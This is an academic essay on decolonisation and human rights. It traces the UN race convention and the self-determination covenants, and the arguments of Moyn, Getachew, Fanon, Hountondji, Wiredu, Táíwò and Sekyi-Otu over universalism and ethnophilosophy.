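The convention against racial discrimination originated in the response to a wave of antisemitic vandalism in Europe and elsewhere in the winter of 1959–60. Some delegations wanted one treaty to cover both racial and religious intolerance. African governments, which were mainly concerned with apartheid, pressed for a separate treaty on race and got it. The United States objected to an article requiring states to outlaw racist propaganda, because it conflicted with American protections for free speech. The United States and Brazil proposed condemning antisemitism by name, and the Soviet Union countered with an amendment that added Zionism. The final text names only apartheid and racial segregation. The Assembly adopted the convention in December 1965 with no votes against.

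The convention was the first UN human rights treaty with its own committee of experts to examine states' reports. One article allows individuals to complain to the committee if their state has agreed to this, and another gives the committee a role in considering petitions from the colonies. The Universal Declaration of 1948 had left out any right of petition, so these articles were a real but limited change. The Danish historian Steven Jensen argues in *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016) that the convention showed what was possible and so helped to end the long deadlock over the covenants, whose drafts had been ready since 1954.

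By 1966 the original covenant had become two, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The General Assembly adopted both without opposition on 16 December 1966. Its president that year was Abdul Rahman Pazhwak of Afghanistan, who had steered the amendments on self-determination through the Third Committee in 1952. Article 1 is the same in both covenants and begins, "All peoples have the right of self-determination."

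The historian Eric Weitz traces self-determination to the German Enlightenment, and Woodrow Wilson and Lenin had both made it a slogan. But *Slavery and Self Determination* argues that it became a universal right only when Asia, Africa and the Caribbean threw off colonial rule. Wilson's principle had not applied to most colonies. Asian and African diplomats kept the term but removed this restriction, and they made self-determination law against the wishes of the states that had first used the term, so it is hard to describe the resulting right as something Europeans imposed on them.

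### The dispute between Burke, Jensen and Moyn

Burke and Jensen place diplomats from Asia, Africa and the Caribbean at the centre of human rights history. In Burke's account, the early Asian and Arab delegations wanted both national independence and individual rights, and did much to defend the universality of the Declaration. Jensen focuses on the 1960s, when Jamaica, Liberia, Ghana and other small states shaped the UN's human rights programme.

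Samuel Moyn disagrees in *The Last Utopia: Human Rights in History* (2010), which has a chapter called "Why Anticolonialism Wasn't a Human Rights Movement". He argues that anticolonialists put their hopes in collective emancipation through the nation, and that rights had always been part of a state's authority over its citizens. New states changed the meaning of human rights, he says, but left them marginal in world politics. In his view, human rights in the present sense are a way of protecting individuals *against* the state through international law, and they became a popular cause only in the 1970s, when people had lost faith in communism, revolution and the new nations. He points out that the *New York Times* printed the phrase "human rights" almost five times as often in 1977 as in any earlier year.

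Newspaper counts are good evidence of what concerned Americans, but much weaker evidence about Indonesia. Burke and colleagues cite the Indonesian nationalist Mohammad Hatta, who recalled in 1956 that when his comrades listened to the Universal Declaration, "it was as if they heard themselves speaking". They also respond to the charge that anticolonialists merely used rights as a tool, arguing that almost every modern political movement has done so and that the charge does not explain why people chose the language of rights over socialism or ethnic nationalism. They argue that people chose it because it was broad enough to express many different grievances.

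One test of Moyn's view is whether new states accepted limits on themselves, since a government that cares only about sovereignty should avoid them. Jamaica, independent since 1962, proposed in 1966 that every party to the covenant on civil and political rights should have to set up a national human rights commission, as its delegate reminded the UN General Assembly. The covenant does not include this duty. Other governments were happy for the UN to investigate South Africa but much less happy for it to investigate them, as Moyn would predict.

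The disagreement is partly about whether "human rights" means an international movement to protect individuals from their governments, which hardly existed in 1960, or claims that people make simply as human beings, which the campaign against the colonial clause clearly made. Moyn's stronger point is that most people who marched for independence marched for a nation. But his account still does little to support the decolonial critique, because it implies that Third World governments altered the concept before Western activists made it popular.

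Western governments were slow to accept the change. Brad Simpson's *Self-Determination, Human Rights, and the End of Empire in the 1970s* (2013) describes how postcolonial states kept calling self-determination the "first right", from which all others derived, while Western nations denied that it was a fundamental human right.

### Getachew on a world without domination

Adom Getachew, whose reading of Haiti also stresses autonomy, questions whether sovereignty was the final goal. In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) she studies Black anticolonial leaders and thinkers, including Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, Eric Williams of Trinidad and Michael Manley of Jamaica. In her account, they saw empire as a worldwide racial hierarchy as well as rule by one country over another. Formal independence and a seat at the UN would not end that hierarchy if foreign companies still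 set the price of cocoa or a great power could topple the government. They therefore tried to build an international order in which no state could dominate another.

In Getachew's account, anticolonial leaders first secured the right to self-determination at the UN. Nkrumah and Williams then sought regional federations in Africa and the Caribbean large enough to resist outside pressure. Finally, in the 1970s, Third World governments demanded a New International Economic Order, with fairer terms of trade and control over their own resources. The federations collapsed or never got started, and wealthy states blocked most of the economic programme.

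Her account, unlike Moyn's, explains why Ghana's 1960 constitution allowed parliament to surrender sovereignty to a union of African states. Leaders who wanted only sovereignty would hardly have offered to give some of it up. Her account is less helpful on individual rights, since states can be free from domination by one another and still have a great deal of domination inside them.

### Governments that dropped individual rights

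In 1958, a year after Ghana's independence, Nkrumah's government gave itself the power to detain people for up to five years without trial. J. B. Danquah, a founder of the independence movement who had become an opponent of the government, died in detention in 1965. Pakistan had its first successful military coup in 1958, and General Ayub Khan replaced the promise of universal rights with a more modest scheme that he considered better suited to an underdeveloped country. Pakistan's delegate had rejected that kind of reasoning in 1950, when the colonial powers used it. In Indonesia, Hatta resigned as vice-president in 1956 after falling out with President Sukarno, who later replaced parliamentary government with what he called "Guided Democracy".

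Burke's book is largely a story of decline, in which dictatorships replaced the democrats of the early 1950s and increasingly rejected the Universal Declaration. In 1968 the Shah of Iran, who jailed his critics, hosted the UN's anniversary conference on human rights in Tehran. Moyn recounts that the delegates celebrated national liberation as the greatest achievement of human rights so far. Burke and colleagues date explicit attacks on human rights as imperialist to the following decade.

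The record of these governments after independence did not refute the case they had made against empire. Menon's argument that the covenant should apply where violations were most frequent also held for the governments in Accra and Karachi, and Danquah's supporters could have used it unchanged. But the record shows that self-determination did not guarantee the other rights, despite the hopes expressed at Bandung.

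### Césaire and Fanon

Aimé Césaire and Frantz Fanon, both from Martinique, were dissatisfied with European universalism and with the alternatives. Decolonial writers treat them as founders.

Césaire sat in the French parliament as a communist until October 1956, when he resigned from the party in an open letter to its leader, Maurice Thorez. He condemned the party's reluctance to face Stalin's crimes and its vote earlier that year to give the government special powers in Algeria. He also objected to what he called "fraternalism", European comrades' habit of acting like elder brothers who led colonised people by the hand. He insisted that the struggle against colonialism and racism was not a minor part of the French workers' struggle, and he wanted Marxism to serve Black peoples rather than the reverse.

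Césaire denied that this made him a separatist. Before the appeal for an enriched universal that Maldonado-Torres quotes, he warns that people can lose themselves by shutting themselves up in the particular or by dissolving in an "emaciated universalism". Ramón Grosfoguel, a Puerto Rican sociologist, reads this as an early statement of the pluriverse. The letter supports his reading to the extent that Césaire refuses to let Europeans alone define the universal. But Césaire condemned Stalin's crimes and French policy in Algeria by a single standard, which he expected Thorez to share. His career also fits badly with the view that anticolonialism simply meant sovereignty. In 1946 he sponsored the law that made Martinique a French department, to win its people equal rights as citizens, and in the letter he asked for autonomy rather than an independent state.

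Fanon, a psychiatrist, joined the Algerian National Liberation Front and published *The Wretched of the Earth* in 1961, the year he died. In its conclusion, he urges readers to leave behind a Europe that never stops talking about Man yet murders human beings wherever it finds them. He warns them against building another Europe, as he thinks the United States did, and calls for a new start for all humanity, including Europeans. In an earlier chapter, he predicts that nationalist elites will take over the settlers' privileges and use nationalism to disguise this. He thinks national consciousness will lead to dictatorship unless it develops into social consciousness and eventually humanism.

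Raghunandan (2025), in *Unsettling Universality*, cites Fanon for the claim that colonialism makes colonised people's rights depend on their adopting the coloniser's outlook, which is a fair account of his diagnosis. However, Fanon also says in his conclusion that European thought has at various times contained all the elements of a solution to humanity's great problems, and that Europeans failed to act on them. This is hard to reconcile with Nelson Maldonado-Torres's reading of Fanon as locating the fault in the modern idea of the human itself. The Ghanaian philosopher Ato Sekyi-Otu has built a defence of universalism on Fanon's work.

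Fanon's defence of violence is a harder problem for the universalist reading. He thought violence could free colonised people from their sense of inferiority. The National Liberation Front killed civilians, and those killings are difficult to reconcile with a humanism that includes everyone. Yet Fanon treated both Algerian fighters and the French policemen who tortured them, and the book's last chapter consists of psychiatric case histories in which he describes how the war damaged both groups.

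Some decolonial scholars now doubt that their field has treated anticolonial writers fairly. Raghunandan reports Temin's (2025) argument that Walter Mignolo's "delinking" from European categories oversimplifies anticolonial traditions because it prioritises knowledge over material and political conditions. The work of Césaire and Fanon supports this argument, since both gave less attention to the European origin of ideas than to the police, plantations and the vote.

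## Hountondji and Wiredu against ethnophilosophy

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu (1931–2022) finished his philosophy degree in Ghana in 1958, a year after independence, without hearing the phrase "African philosophy". Wiredu (1998) recalls in *Toward Decolonizing African Philosophy and Religion* that his teachers' job was to teach Western philosophy, and that only the departments of religion and anthropology studied African thought. Wiredu and Paulin Hountondji (1942–2024), of Benin, both wanted to free African philosophy from colonial influence. They also thought that a good argument is good everywhere, and they opposed the belief, then popular among European and African scholars, that each African people has a collective philosophy of its own.

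### Tempels on Bantu philosophy

The belief owed much to Placide Tempels, a Belgian missionary in the Congo, whose *Bantu Philosophy* came out in French in 1945. The Bantu are the many peoples of central, eastern and southern Africa who speak related languages. Tempels was arguing against the French scholar Lucien Lévy-Bruhl, who had written that "primitive" people were indifferent to logic. Tempels replied that anyone who denies these people a system of thought "excludes them thereby from the category of men" (Tempels 1959, English translation).

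1. Bantu who have become Christians or adopted European ways go back to older practices when they are in danger or pain.
2. Behaviour that is so widespread and lasts so long must rest on a logical system of ideas about the universe, life and death.
3. The Bantu therefore have an ontology, a theory of what exists, even if they cannot state it.

Premise 2 is weak, because habit and social pressure can also keep a custom going for centuries. Europeans have shaken hands for a very long time without sharing any metaphysical beliefs about the practice.

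In Tempels's account, Europeans think of being as "that which is", while the Bantu think of it as force. A person's vital force can grow or shrink. God has the most, followed by the founders of the clans, the other dead, the living in order of seniority, and then animals, plants and minerals. Tempels claimed that White people had entered this order as elders, with more force than any Black person.

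Tempels did not expect an ordinary African to explain any of this, and thought Europeans should set it out systematically. He wrote for those who wished to "civilize, educate and raise the Bantu", above all missionaries. Aimé Césaire mocked the book in his *Discourse on Colonialism*. He noted that Tempels portrayed the Bantu as wanting the white man's respect more than better wages, and that this portrayal suited their employers.

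Many African scholars nevertheless took up the idea. The most careful was Alexis Kagame, a Rwandan priest who set out in 1956 to check Tempels's theory against the grammar of his own language, Kinyarwanda. He found four basic categories in the language: beings with intelligence, beings without it, place and time, and manner.

### Hountondji's objections

In *On 'African Philosophy'*, Hountondji (1983) called this kind of work "ethnophilosophy", meaning anthropology with philosophical pretensions. He had studied in Paris under the Marxist Louis Althusser and written his doctoral thesis on the German philosopher Edmund Husserl.

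Hountondji's main objection was to the assumption that everybody in a small society agrees, which he calls the "myth of primitive unanimity" in *African Philosophy, Myth and Reality* (1983). People use "European philosophy" to mean the work of particular authors who disagreed with one another, not beliefs that all Europeans unknowingly share. When applied to Africa, the word "philosophy" instead means a set of unstated beliefs that everyone holds. Hountondji quotes the Kenyan philosopher Henry Odera Oruka, who complained that people similarly pass off superstition as "African religion" and dictatorship as "African democracy". Hountondji wanted "philosophy" to mean the same thing on every continent, though he did not expect philosophers everywhere to discuss the same subjects.

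Hountondji also argued that nobody could check the ethnophilosophers' claims. Tempels held that for the Bantu, being is force. Kagame disagreed, saying that Bantu and European thought both recognise a static and a dynamic side of things and differ only in emphasis. Readers can check rival interpretations of Hegel against his books, but there was no Bantu philosophical text to consult. Proverbs, tales and dynastic poems exist, but the people who composed them did not offer them as philosophy. Hountondji concluded that Tempels and Kagame had each presented his own philosophy as that of the Bantu.

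This goes slightly too far. A linguist can check Kagame's claims about Kinyarwanda grammar, and a fieldworker can ask people what they believe about the dead. The further claim that the grammar and the beliefs express a single philosophy is much harder to check. Tempels's test was that the Bantu would hear his account and tell him he had understood them. But people living under colonial rule had reasons to agree with a missionary, so their agreement would prove little.

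Hountondji's third objection was that Tempels had written about Africans for Europeans, and that his African successors were still writing for Europeans, the only readers they expected to challenge them. In Tempels's book the African is "a voiceless face under private investigation" and never takes part in the discussion. Aníbal Quijano later made a similar complaint about European philosophy.

Hountondji drew a different conclusion from Africa's dependence on Europe than many decolonial writers do. He thought that people who address foreigners feel pressure to display whatever makes them distinctive, and often end up acting out the foreigners' stereotypes. Africans arguing with one another would not feel this pressure, and would take an interest in the science of other continents to improve their own. On this view, the search for a uniquely African philosophy is itself a product of dependence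 on Europe, and a debate within Africa would be more universal.

He therefore defined African philosophy as the texts that Africans have written and themselves described as philosophical. The definition includes Kagame and excludes Tempels. It also includes Wiredu's articles on Kant and the work of Anton Wilhelm Amo, who was born in what is now Ghana and taught at German universities in the eighteenth century. For Hountondji, philosophy consists of arguments that individuals put forward in their own names and write down so that others can criticise them.

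Such criticism requires free speech, which many African governments were suppressing. Hountondji taught in the Congo in the early 1970s under the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko and later wrote that Mobutu's supporters used "traditional philosophy" to excuse atrocities. If a people has only one philosophy, a ruler can claim to speak for it and treat anyone who disagrees as a foreigner.

### Scholarship for foreign readers

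Hountondji calls research that answers to outsiders "extraversion". He compares African research to the colonial economy most fully in the essay *Scientific Dependence in Africa Today* (1990). Colonies exported raw materials for European factories to process, and scholars in Africa similarly collected data and sent it abroad, where others turned it into theory.

In *Knowledge of Africa, Knowledge by Africans*, Hountondji (2008) describes African scholars choosing subjects that interest Western readers and publishing in journals based outside Africa. Even the journals published in Africa have more readers elsewhere. Because the scholars write in European languages, most of their fellow citizens cannot follow the discussion. Scholars therefore hold a "vertical" conversation with colleagues in the North, and few hold a "horizontal" one with other Africans. He took as his model the German study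 of Africa, in which scholars wrote in German, mainly for one another, and foreigners translated whatever they found useful. He accepted that African universities had improved a great deal since the 1950s.

Akoleowo, in *Extraversion, Scientific Dependency and the Democratisation of Knowledge*, points out that this part of Hountondji's work has attracted far less attention than his attack on ethnophilosophy. Here he explains colonial power over knowledge without depending on a genetic argument. A theory worked out in Paris can be true in Cotonou, but if only people in Paris decide which questions deserve research, nobody may study the ones that matter most in Cotonou. The criticism also applies to Hountondji himself, who wrote his best-known book in French and published it in Paris.

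### Wiredu's test by translation

Wiredu defined decolonisation in philosophy as removing all "undue" influences of the colonial past, and stressed the word "undue". He thought it would be madness to reject a valid or useful method or idea because colonisers had brought it. The Diversity Reading List quotes the positive half of his programme, which was to use African conceptual schemes, as far as is judicious, even on the most technical problems of contemporary philosophy.

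Wiredu considered an idea colonial when someone holds it without "due reflection". By this standard, an African who accepts Christianity only because of a mission-school upbringing is intellectually colonised, unlike one who has examined it and found it true. Wiredu also applied the standard to categories of thought. Western scholars had long described African beliefs with pairs of terms such as "spiritual" and "physical" or "religious" and "secular", and had concluded that Africans see spirits everywhere and are religious in all things. Few had asked whether the languages of the people they described contained these contrasts.

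His test was to restate a philosophical claim in an African language, in his case Akan, which millions of Ghanaians speak, and see what became of it. His essay "The Concept of Truth in the Akan Language" gives a good example. Many Western philosophers have held that a statement is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact, and they have worked hard to explain what this correspondence is. But Akan, as Osha (1999), in *Kwasi Wiredu and the Problems of Conceptual Decolonization*, reports, has no one word for truth. The noun *nokware* mostly means truthfulness. To call a statement true, a speaker says *ɛte saa*, "it is so", and the phrase for a fact is *nea ɛte saa*, "what is so". In Akan, the theory therefore comes out roughly as follows:

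- A statement is so if and only if it agrees with what is so.

Nobody would deny this, but it explains nothing. English has two nouns, "truth" and "fact", so there seem to be two things whose relation needs a theory. Akan uses one expression for both, so the puzzle hardly arises. Wiredu concluded that part of the problem depends on the vocabulary of English and similar languages, not on human thought in general. An English speaker can confirm this by replacing "true" with "so". Wiredu did not conclude that the correspondence theory is false, and other questions about truth remain in Akan, such as how anyone can tell that something is so.

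Other claims survive translation. Akan elders are likely to remind someone who contradicts himself that *nokware mu nni abra*, "there is no conflict in truth". Wiredu identifies this as the law of non-contradiction, that nothing can both be the case and not be the case. He also finds the law of excluded middle, that a thing either is the case or is not, in a rebuke to people who reject both an option and its opposite: "you will not stand and you will not lie". The saying about truth is a good match, but the rebuke is a weaker one, because a person can avoid both standing and lying by sitting down. Akan speakers had not developed logic as a formal discipline, and Wiredu wanted African scholars to take it up and build on Western results, while watching for any that depended on the grammar of European languages.

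Failure to translate an idea does not show whether it is sound, because a language may lack the means to express something true, as every language once lacked words for electrons. Wiredu recognised this, writing that when a foreign category makes no sense in African thought, the fault will sometimes lie with the category and sometimes with African thought. To tell which, a philosopher needs reasons that speakers of both languages can assess. Wiredu's treatment of mind shows how difficult this is. Descartes thought the mind was a thing without a location, whereas Wiredu held that Akan speakers treat it as a capacity to think. Wiredu hoped to show that the Akan conception was better, but Quansah, in an article summarised on PhilPeople, examines his argument and finds that theorising in African languages is a challenging way to decolonise philosophy.

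### Biology and communication

Wiredu is confident that such reasons exist because of his theory of cultural universals, which he set out in *Cultural Universals and Particulars* (1996). The theory includes an argument from the fact of communication.

1. People from different cultures communicate, and a person born into one culture can learn the language of any other.
2. They could not do this unless they shared some concepts and some rules of reasoning.
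3. Some concepts and rules of reasoning are therefore common to all cultures.

The explanation is biological, since people everywhere have the same kind of body and basic needs, and can all perceive, generalise and draw inferences. Communication then turns a human organism into a thinking person. The truth example supports premise 2, because Wiredu could explain to English readers, in English, exactly where their theory runs into trouble in Akan. If the two languages had nothing in common, he could not even have told them there was a problem.

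The argument establishes less about ethics. In *Wiredu's Empirical Metaphysics*, Sands lists two universals that Wiredu recognised, the need to communicate and a morality based on the Golden Rule, both of which cultures express in their own customs. Wiredu reasoned that no society could last if its members ignored one another's interests. That seems right, but it only shows that every society needs such a rule among its own members. Europeans who dealt fairly with one another ran slave plantations for centuries. To reach moral universalism, Wiredu also needs the ethical claim that there is no good reason to limit this rule to one's own society, and biology cannot establish that claim.

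His Akan sources also contain a possible difficulty for human rights. Sands explains that in this tradition people achieve personhood when their community esteems their conduct. Decolonial critics object to European ideas of the human because those ideas set tests, and this looks like another test. Wiredu answered in *An Akan Perspective on Human Rights* (1990) that the Akan also believe every human being is owed basic respect because each receives an *okra*, a life principle, from God. A person can fail to earn esteem without losing that respect. This gives the Akan their own religious basis for equal dignity, although someone who doubts the theology will need a different one.

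### Was Hountondji's standard European?

*The African intellectual* recounts that some of Hountondji's critics called him a Western stooge, and even a Trojan horse for a second civilising mission. Their more serious complaint was that he took his idea of philosophy as explicit, written argument from Europe and dismissed the oral traditions through which most Africans had passed on their ideas.

Hountondji acknowledged that his standard for philosophy came from Europe. He wrote in 2008 that he had grown up in a tradition, running from Plato through Descartes and Kant to Husserl, that regards philosophy as the most self-conscious of all disciplines. But he also accused Europeans of inconsistency, because they defined their own philosophy as self-conscious thought and then credited Africans with a philosophy that Africans didn't know they had. This criticism holds whether or not the European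 definition is correct.

Hountondji's emphasis on writing is harder to defend. Writing lets distant and future readers examine an argument, but people can also argue well in conversation, as Socrates did without writing anything. Hountondji replied that Socrates entered the history of philosophy only because his followers wrote down what he said. That explains how later generations came to know of him, but he was a philosopher before anyone recorded his words.

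From the 1970s, Odera Oruka and his colleagues looked for philosophers by interviewing Kenyan elders with a reputation for wisdom, most of whom had little or no Western schooling. He distinguished "folk sages", who knew their community's beliefs well and passed them on, from "philosophic sages", who examined those beliefs, gave reasons and sometimes rejected them. The interviews support Hountondji's attack on unanimity, since they record individuals who disagreed with their neighbours. They also count against his demand for texts, because the elders had worked out their ideas before anyone wrote them down.

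The Nigerian philosopher Peter Bodunrin objected that a trained philosopher's questions may have drawn out the philosophy, which would make it a joint product. The interviews also took place after decades of missions and colonial rule, so they provide little evidence of what elders thought in 1800. But Plato's dialogues depend on leading questions too, and joint work by an elder and a professor is very different from a missionary's account of what a whole people unknowingly believes.

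In *Née du désastre*, Norman Ajari (2015) shows that Hountondji also had opponents among fellow critics of ethnophilosophy. Ajari accuses him of scientism and of confining philosophy to the theory of knowledge. He prefers the Cameroonian philosopher Fabien Eboussi Boulaga, who drew an ethics from African traditions without looking for glorious ancestors. This is a fair criticism of Hountondji's early essays, in which he says little about how anyone should live.

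### Etieyibo's defence of communal thought

Edwin Etieyibo, a Nigerian-Canadian philosopher in Johannesburg, defends ethnophilosophy itself in *Hountondji, Unanimism, and the Possibility of a Communal Mind* (2025). He restates Hountondji's argument as follows: philosophy is a purely rational activity; rationality belongs to individual minds; therefore philosophy belongs to individual minds. Etieyibo rejects the second premise. Some philosophers of mind hold that thinking can extend into notebooks and phones, and others that groups can have beliefs and intentions. In ordinary speech, too, "the people have decided" doesn't mean that everyone agreed.

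Etieyibo argues that unanimity of this kind leaves room for individuals. He cites Wiredu's account of decision by consensus, in which members agree on what to do but keep their own opinions. He thinks a community's proverbs come from a similar process, and notes that they may conflict. In reply to the worry about Mobutu, he says that dictators may be using a distorted version of tradition, and that they would find other excuses if philosophers gave up the idea. He adds that anyone who speaks of Yoruba or Zulu culture already accepts some kind of unanimity.

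A group can hold a position that some of its members reject, as a council sometimes does. But a council decides by meeting and talking, and everyone can find out what it decided. Tempels described no such procedure by which the Bantu had settled on a theory of being, and he thought the theory governed all their thinking. Etieyibo therefore defends a more modest idea than the one Hountondji attacked. Conflicting proverbs even support Hountondji's view that African societies contained disagreement. Hountondji did not think of reasoning as solitary, since he wrote that science comes from discussion, but he required somebody to take responsibility for each claim so that others would know whom to question.

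### Hountondji's later work and the use of local knowledge

Hountondji spent much of his later career on the kind of material he had once seemed to dismiss. He edited *Endogenous Knowledge* (French 1994, English 1997), in which African researchers examine local knowledge in fields such as metalworking, medicine and divination. In 2008 he called for Africans to take possession of the knowledge others had accumulated about them, and to combine it with a "critical re-appropriation" of their own knowledge. Etieyibo recalls that when they met at a conference in 2019, Hountondji acknowledged that his view of ethnophilosophy had shifted, but said it had not shifted in the way some people imagined.

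The change is smaller than it looks, because Hountondji had objected to attributing an unspoken philosophy to a whole people, whereas a healer who says that a certain plant lowers fever is making an explicit claim that others can test. If the claim passes, it is knowledge everywhere. Researchers who ignore it because it comes from a village healer make the same mistake as people who reject logic because colonisers brought it.

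Hountondji and Wiredu agreed on this point. Wiredu wrote that if a principle of logic is valid, "it is of no consequence where its discoverer comes from", and concluded that Africa and the West can each learn from the other. He saw decolonising concepts and defending universals as parts of one project. He could criticise a European concept only by standards that are not exclusively European, and he could show that a supposed universal is a local habit of English only by comparing English with another language. Walter Mignolo would give up that comparison by his proposal to stop arguing inside European categories. Although colonialism had placed African philosophers in both the African and the Western tradition, Wiredu saw an advantage in belonging to both, because each offers concepts that the other lacks.

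Wiredu's programme has advanced slowly. Shabane (2021) complains in *Conversational Thinking as a Method of Conceptual Decolonization* that it has stalled. Wiredu expected African philosophers to use European languages for international debate until the continent had a common language, and he published mostly in English. Richmond Kwesi and other philosophers at the University of Ghana are still working on the method. The GloPhi Center's *Philosophizing in Akan* (2025) is about Kwesi's approach to philosophising in that language. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who shares Wiredu's belief in universal standards, has since argued that philosophers should stop describing such work as decolonisation.

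## Táíwò and Sekyi-Otu against the decolonisation of ideas

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian-born philosopher at Cornell University, approves of much of what Wiredu called conceptual decolonisation but objects to the name. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022) he asks scholars to use "decolonisation" only for the winning of self-government. (He is not Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, the younger philosopher at Georgetown University known for his work on reparations.) The book's title went against academic opinion. Times Higher Education's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) cites the magazine's 2020 survey, in which 71 per cent of respondents, and 81 per cent of those who did not describe themselves as white, agreed that decolonising the curriculum was important.

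### Two meanings of decolonisation

Táíwò acknowledges the harm colonial rule did. When he was at school in Ibadan, students from Cotonou, in what is now Benin, visited for a week. The hosts practised their French and the visitors their English. They discovered only on the last evening that most of them were Yoruba and could have talked in their own language.

Táíwò distinguishes two meanings of decolonisation. Decolonisation1 is "making a colony into a self-governing entity", which all of Africa except Western Sahara has achieved. Decolonisation2 is the demand that a former colony give up every idea, institution and practice that "retains even the slightest whiff of the colonial past", or else count as still colonised. He supports decolonisation1 and rejects decolonisation2. Some writers go further and say decolonisation will be complete only when all domination has ended. Táíwò points out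 that no society has reached that condition, so by this definition no former colony could ever finish decolonising.

Táíwò complains that the word explains too little. Scholars apply it to literature, medicine, economics and religion alike, and seldom show what colonialism contributed in each case. He wants anyone who proposes to decolonise something to answer four questions about it:

1. Did colonialism cause it, or only influence it? Táíwò borrows a test from the law of negligence, which asks whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act.
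2. Which colonialism? Settlers dominated in some parts of Africa, while elsewhere Europeans mainly extracted wealth. France and Portugal at first promised citizenship to Africans who assimilated, and Britain never did.
3. Why has it lasted? Colonial power may still sustain it, but people may also have kept it from inertia or because they wanted it.
4. If colonialism did cause it, does that matter now? Anthropology has colonial origins, but African anthropologists use it to study their own societies.

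The fourth question extends the objection to genetic arguments from ideas to institutions.

### Jùjú music

Táíwò's favourite example is jùjú, a popular Yoruba music. It grew out of a performing culture that spread with Christianity in West Africa from the early nineteenth century, and its core instruments came from abroad. King Sunny Adé, one of its two great stars, played the guitar, and his music also used accordions, trap drums and the Hawaiian guitar.

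Colonial rule probably fails the "but for" test here, since traders and missionaries could have brought these instruments to Lagos without it. After independence, Nigerians kept jùjú because they liked it. Removing the foreign element would mean taking out the guitars, which would leave something closer to àpàlà, a Yoruba style that uses no European instruments. Anyone who kept the guitars because Adé had made them his own would no longer be judging the music by its origin. If purists insist that jùjú isn't African, Táíwò would rather stop calling it African than give it up.

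The example is a good argument against rejecting things because of their origin, but few decolonial writers have proposed rejecting foreign instruments such as the guitar. They would more likely ask who controls the business. Island Records, a London label, signed Adé in 1982 and dropped him after three albums. Musicians can make a foreign instrument their own and still depend on foreign companies to reach listeners abroad, much as the scholars Hountondji described depended on foreign journals. Someone can use Táíwò's four questions to find this kind of dependence, but only by asking them about the record industry as well as the music.

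### Modernity and colonial rule

Táíwò also argues that critics credit colonialism with things that Africans took from elsewhere. He uses "modernity" mainly to mean the principles that individuals should direct their own lives and that nobody has to obey a government they haven't consented to. Colonial rule violated both principles, so in his view it obstructed modernity in Africa.

West Africans had already met these principles through trade, travel and missions, and African Christians who had returned from slavery in the Americas helped spread them. In 1868 chiefs and educated men on the Gold Coast, now Ghana, founded the Fante Confederation, and in 1871 they gave it a written constitution. British officials arrested its ministers. Marshall (2022), in *Decolonization and its discontents*, mentions the Egba United Government, in what is now Nigeria, as another of Táíwò's examples of African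 demands for democratic government.

Colonial officials preferred to govern through chiefs they had picked for obedience, a system known as indirect rule. As Hull explains in *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*, officials wrote down "traditional" laws, many of which Africans had long regarded as obsolete. Most people could not own land, because the chief disposed of it for them, and could not vote, because the chief supposedly represented them. Táíwò calls this freezing of custom "sociocryonics". It complicates any attempt to replace colonial institutions with traditional ones, because British officials may have done more to create a chief's powers than to inspire the demand for an elected parliament.

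Marshall doubts that modernity and colonialism separate so cleanly. She cites the anthropologist Sidney Mintz, who held that non-Western people were part of the modern system from the beginning, because the capitalist world economy needed their land and labour. How far they could enjoy its ideals remained in question. Marshall and Táíwò partly mean different things by "modernity". The plantation violated modernity if the word means a set of principles, but was part of it if the word means an economic system. Táíwò's definition makes his case a little too easy, since he can count every harm as a betrayal of modernity. He therefore needs evidence that people acted on the principles independently of colonial rule, and the Fante constitution provides some.

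### Senghor and the freedom to choose

Táíwò's most serious charge is that decolonisation2 denies that Africans can choose ideas and remake them. He examines the philosopher Tsenay Serequeberhan's criticism of Léopold Sédar Senghor, the poet who became the first president of Senegal. Senghor called colonisation "a necessary evil" from which good could come if the formerly colonised willed it. Serequeberhan attributes this view to a colonial education and compares people like Senghor to the ape in Kafka's story, who learns to imitate his captors.

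Táíwò reads Senghor more fairly by pointing to the end of the same passage, where Senghor says the real evil was that colonial rule took away Africans' freedom to choose which European contributions suited them. Still, Senghor's word "necessary" is hard to defend, since Africans could have chosen European ideas without being conquered. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania is a better example for Táíwò. He condemned colonialism but remained a Catholic, admired John Stuart Mill and translated *Julius Caesar* into Swahili. However, he also ran a one-party state, which departed from Mill's liberalism.

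Quijano explained such cases by arguing that colonial rule shaped the imagination of the people under it. Táíwò wants evidence for this in each case. Daniel Fágúnwà wrote his novels in Yoruba while working with the colonial authorities in Nigeria, whereas Wole Soyinka chose English at the time of independence. Colonial pressure alone cannot explain why the writer closer to the colonial government chose the African language. But a writer's choice of language also depends on schools and publishers, and the students in Ibadan had not chosen whether to learn English or French. Táíwò shows that Africans made real choices, though colonial rule had often narrowed their options.

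### Sekyi-Otu on judging empire

Táíwò relies at several points on the Ghanaian philosopher Ato Sekyi-Otu, who goes further and argues that criticism of empire requires universals. In *Left Universalism, Africacentric Essays* (2018), Sekyi-Otu calls universalism an "inescapable presupposition" of ethical judgement.

1. People who condemn colonial conquest mean that it was wrong, and not merely that they disliked it.
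2. They mean that it was wrong for the conquerors, who had different customs and may have approved of it.
3. To justify this, they need a reason that does not depend on the customs of either side, such as the fact that the conquered were human beings.
4. Anyone who condemns conquest and gives reasons for doing so therefore relies on a standard that holds across cultures.

Sekyi-Otu's first chapter takes its title from an Akan question, "Is she not also a human being?" People ask it when someone has treated another person badly. The Akan pronoun has no gender, and he chose "she" to stress that women are included. He also cites a Luo saying from East Africa, "We too are human beings." His argument doesn't require either expression to be older than colonial rule, because he is describing how people argue. For the same reason, he avoids Hountondji's objection to ethnophilosophy. He claims only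 that an Akan speaker can put this question to a neighbour and expect an answer, not that the Akan all hold one theory of humanity.

In *Ethnocentric Universalism*, Irikefe quotes a related argument by the philosopher Serene Khader, who says that if relativism were true, the moral views of colonised people would have no "moral purchase on Westerners". An Algerian who denounced torture would be reporting Algerian values, and a French officer could answer that his own values were different.

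Sekyi-Otu also argues, according to New Frame's *Affirming a critical universalism* (2019), that rejecting universalism altogether because Europeans abused it is "the last word of the imperial act". European colonisers claimed that they alone spoke for humanity, and a critic who stops speaking for humanity because they accept that claim leaves universalism to Europe. This is a strong reply to the objection that universalism is European in origin, provided that people outside Europe did reason in universal terms. The Akan question suggests that they did, and Cugoano's book confirms it.

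### Unavoidable claims and true ones

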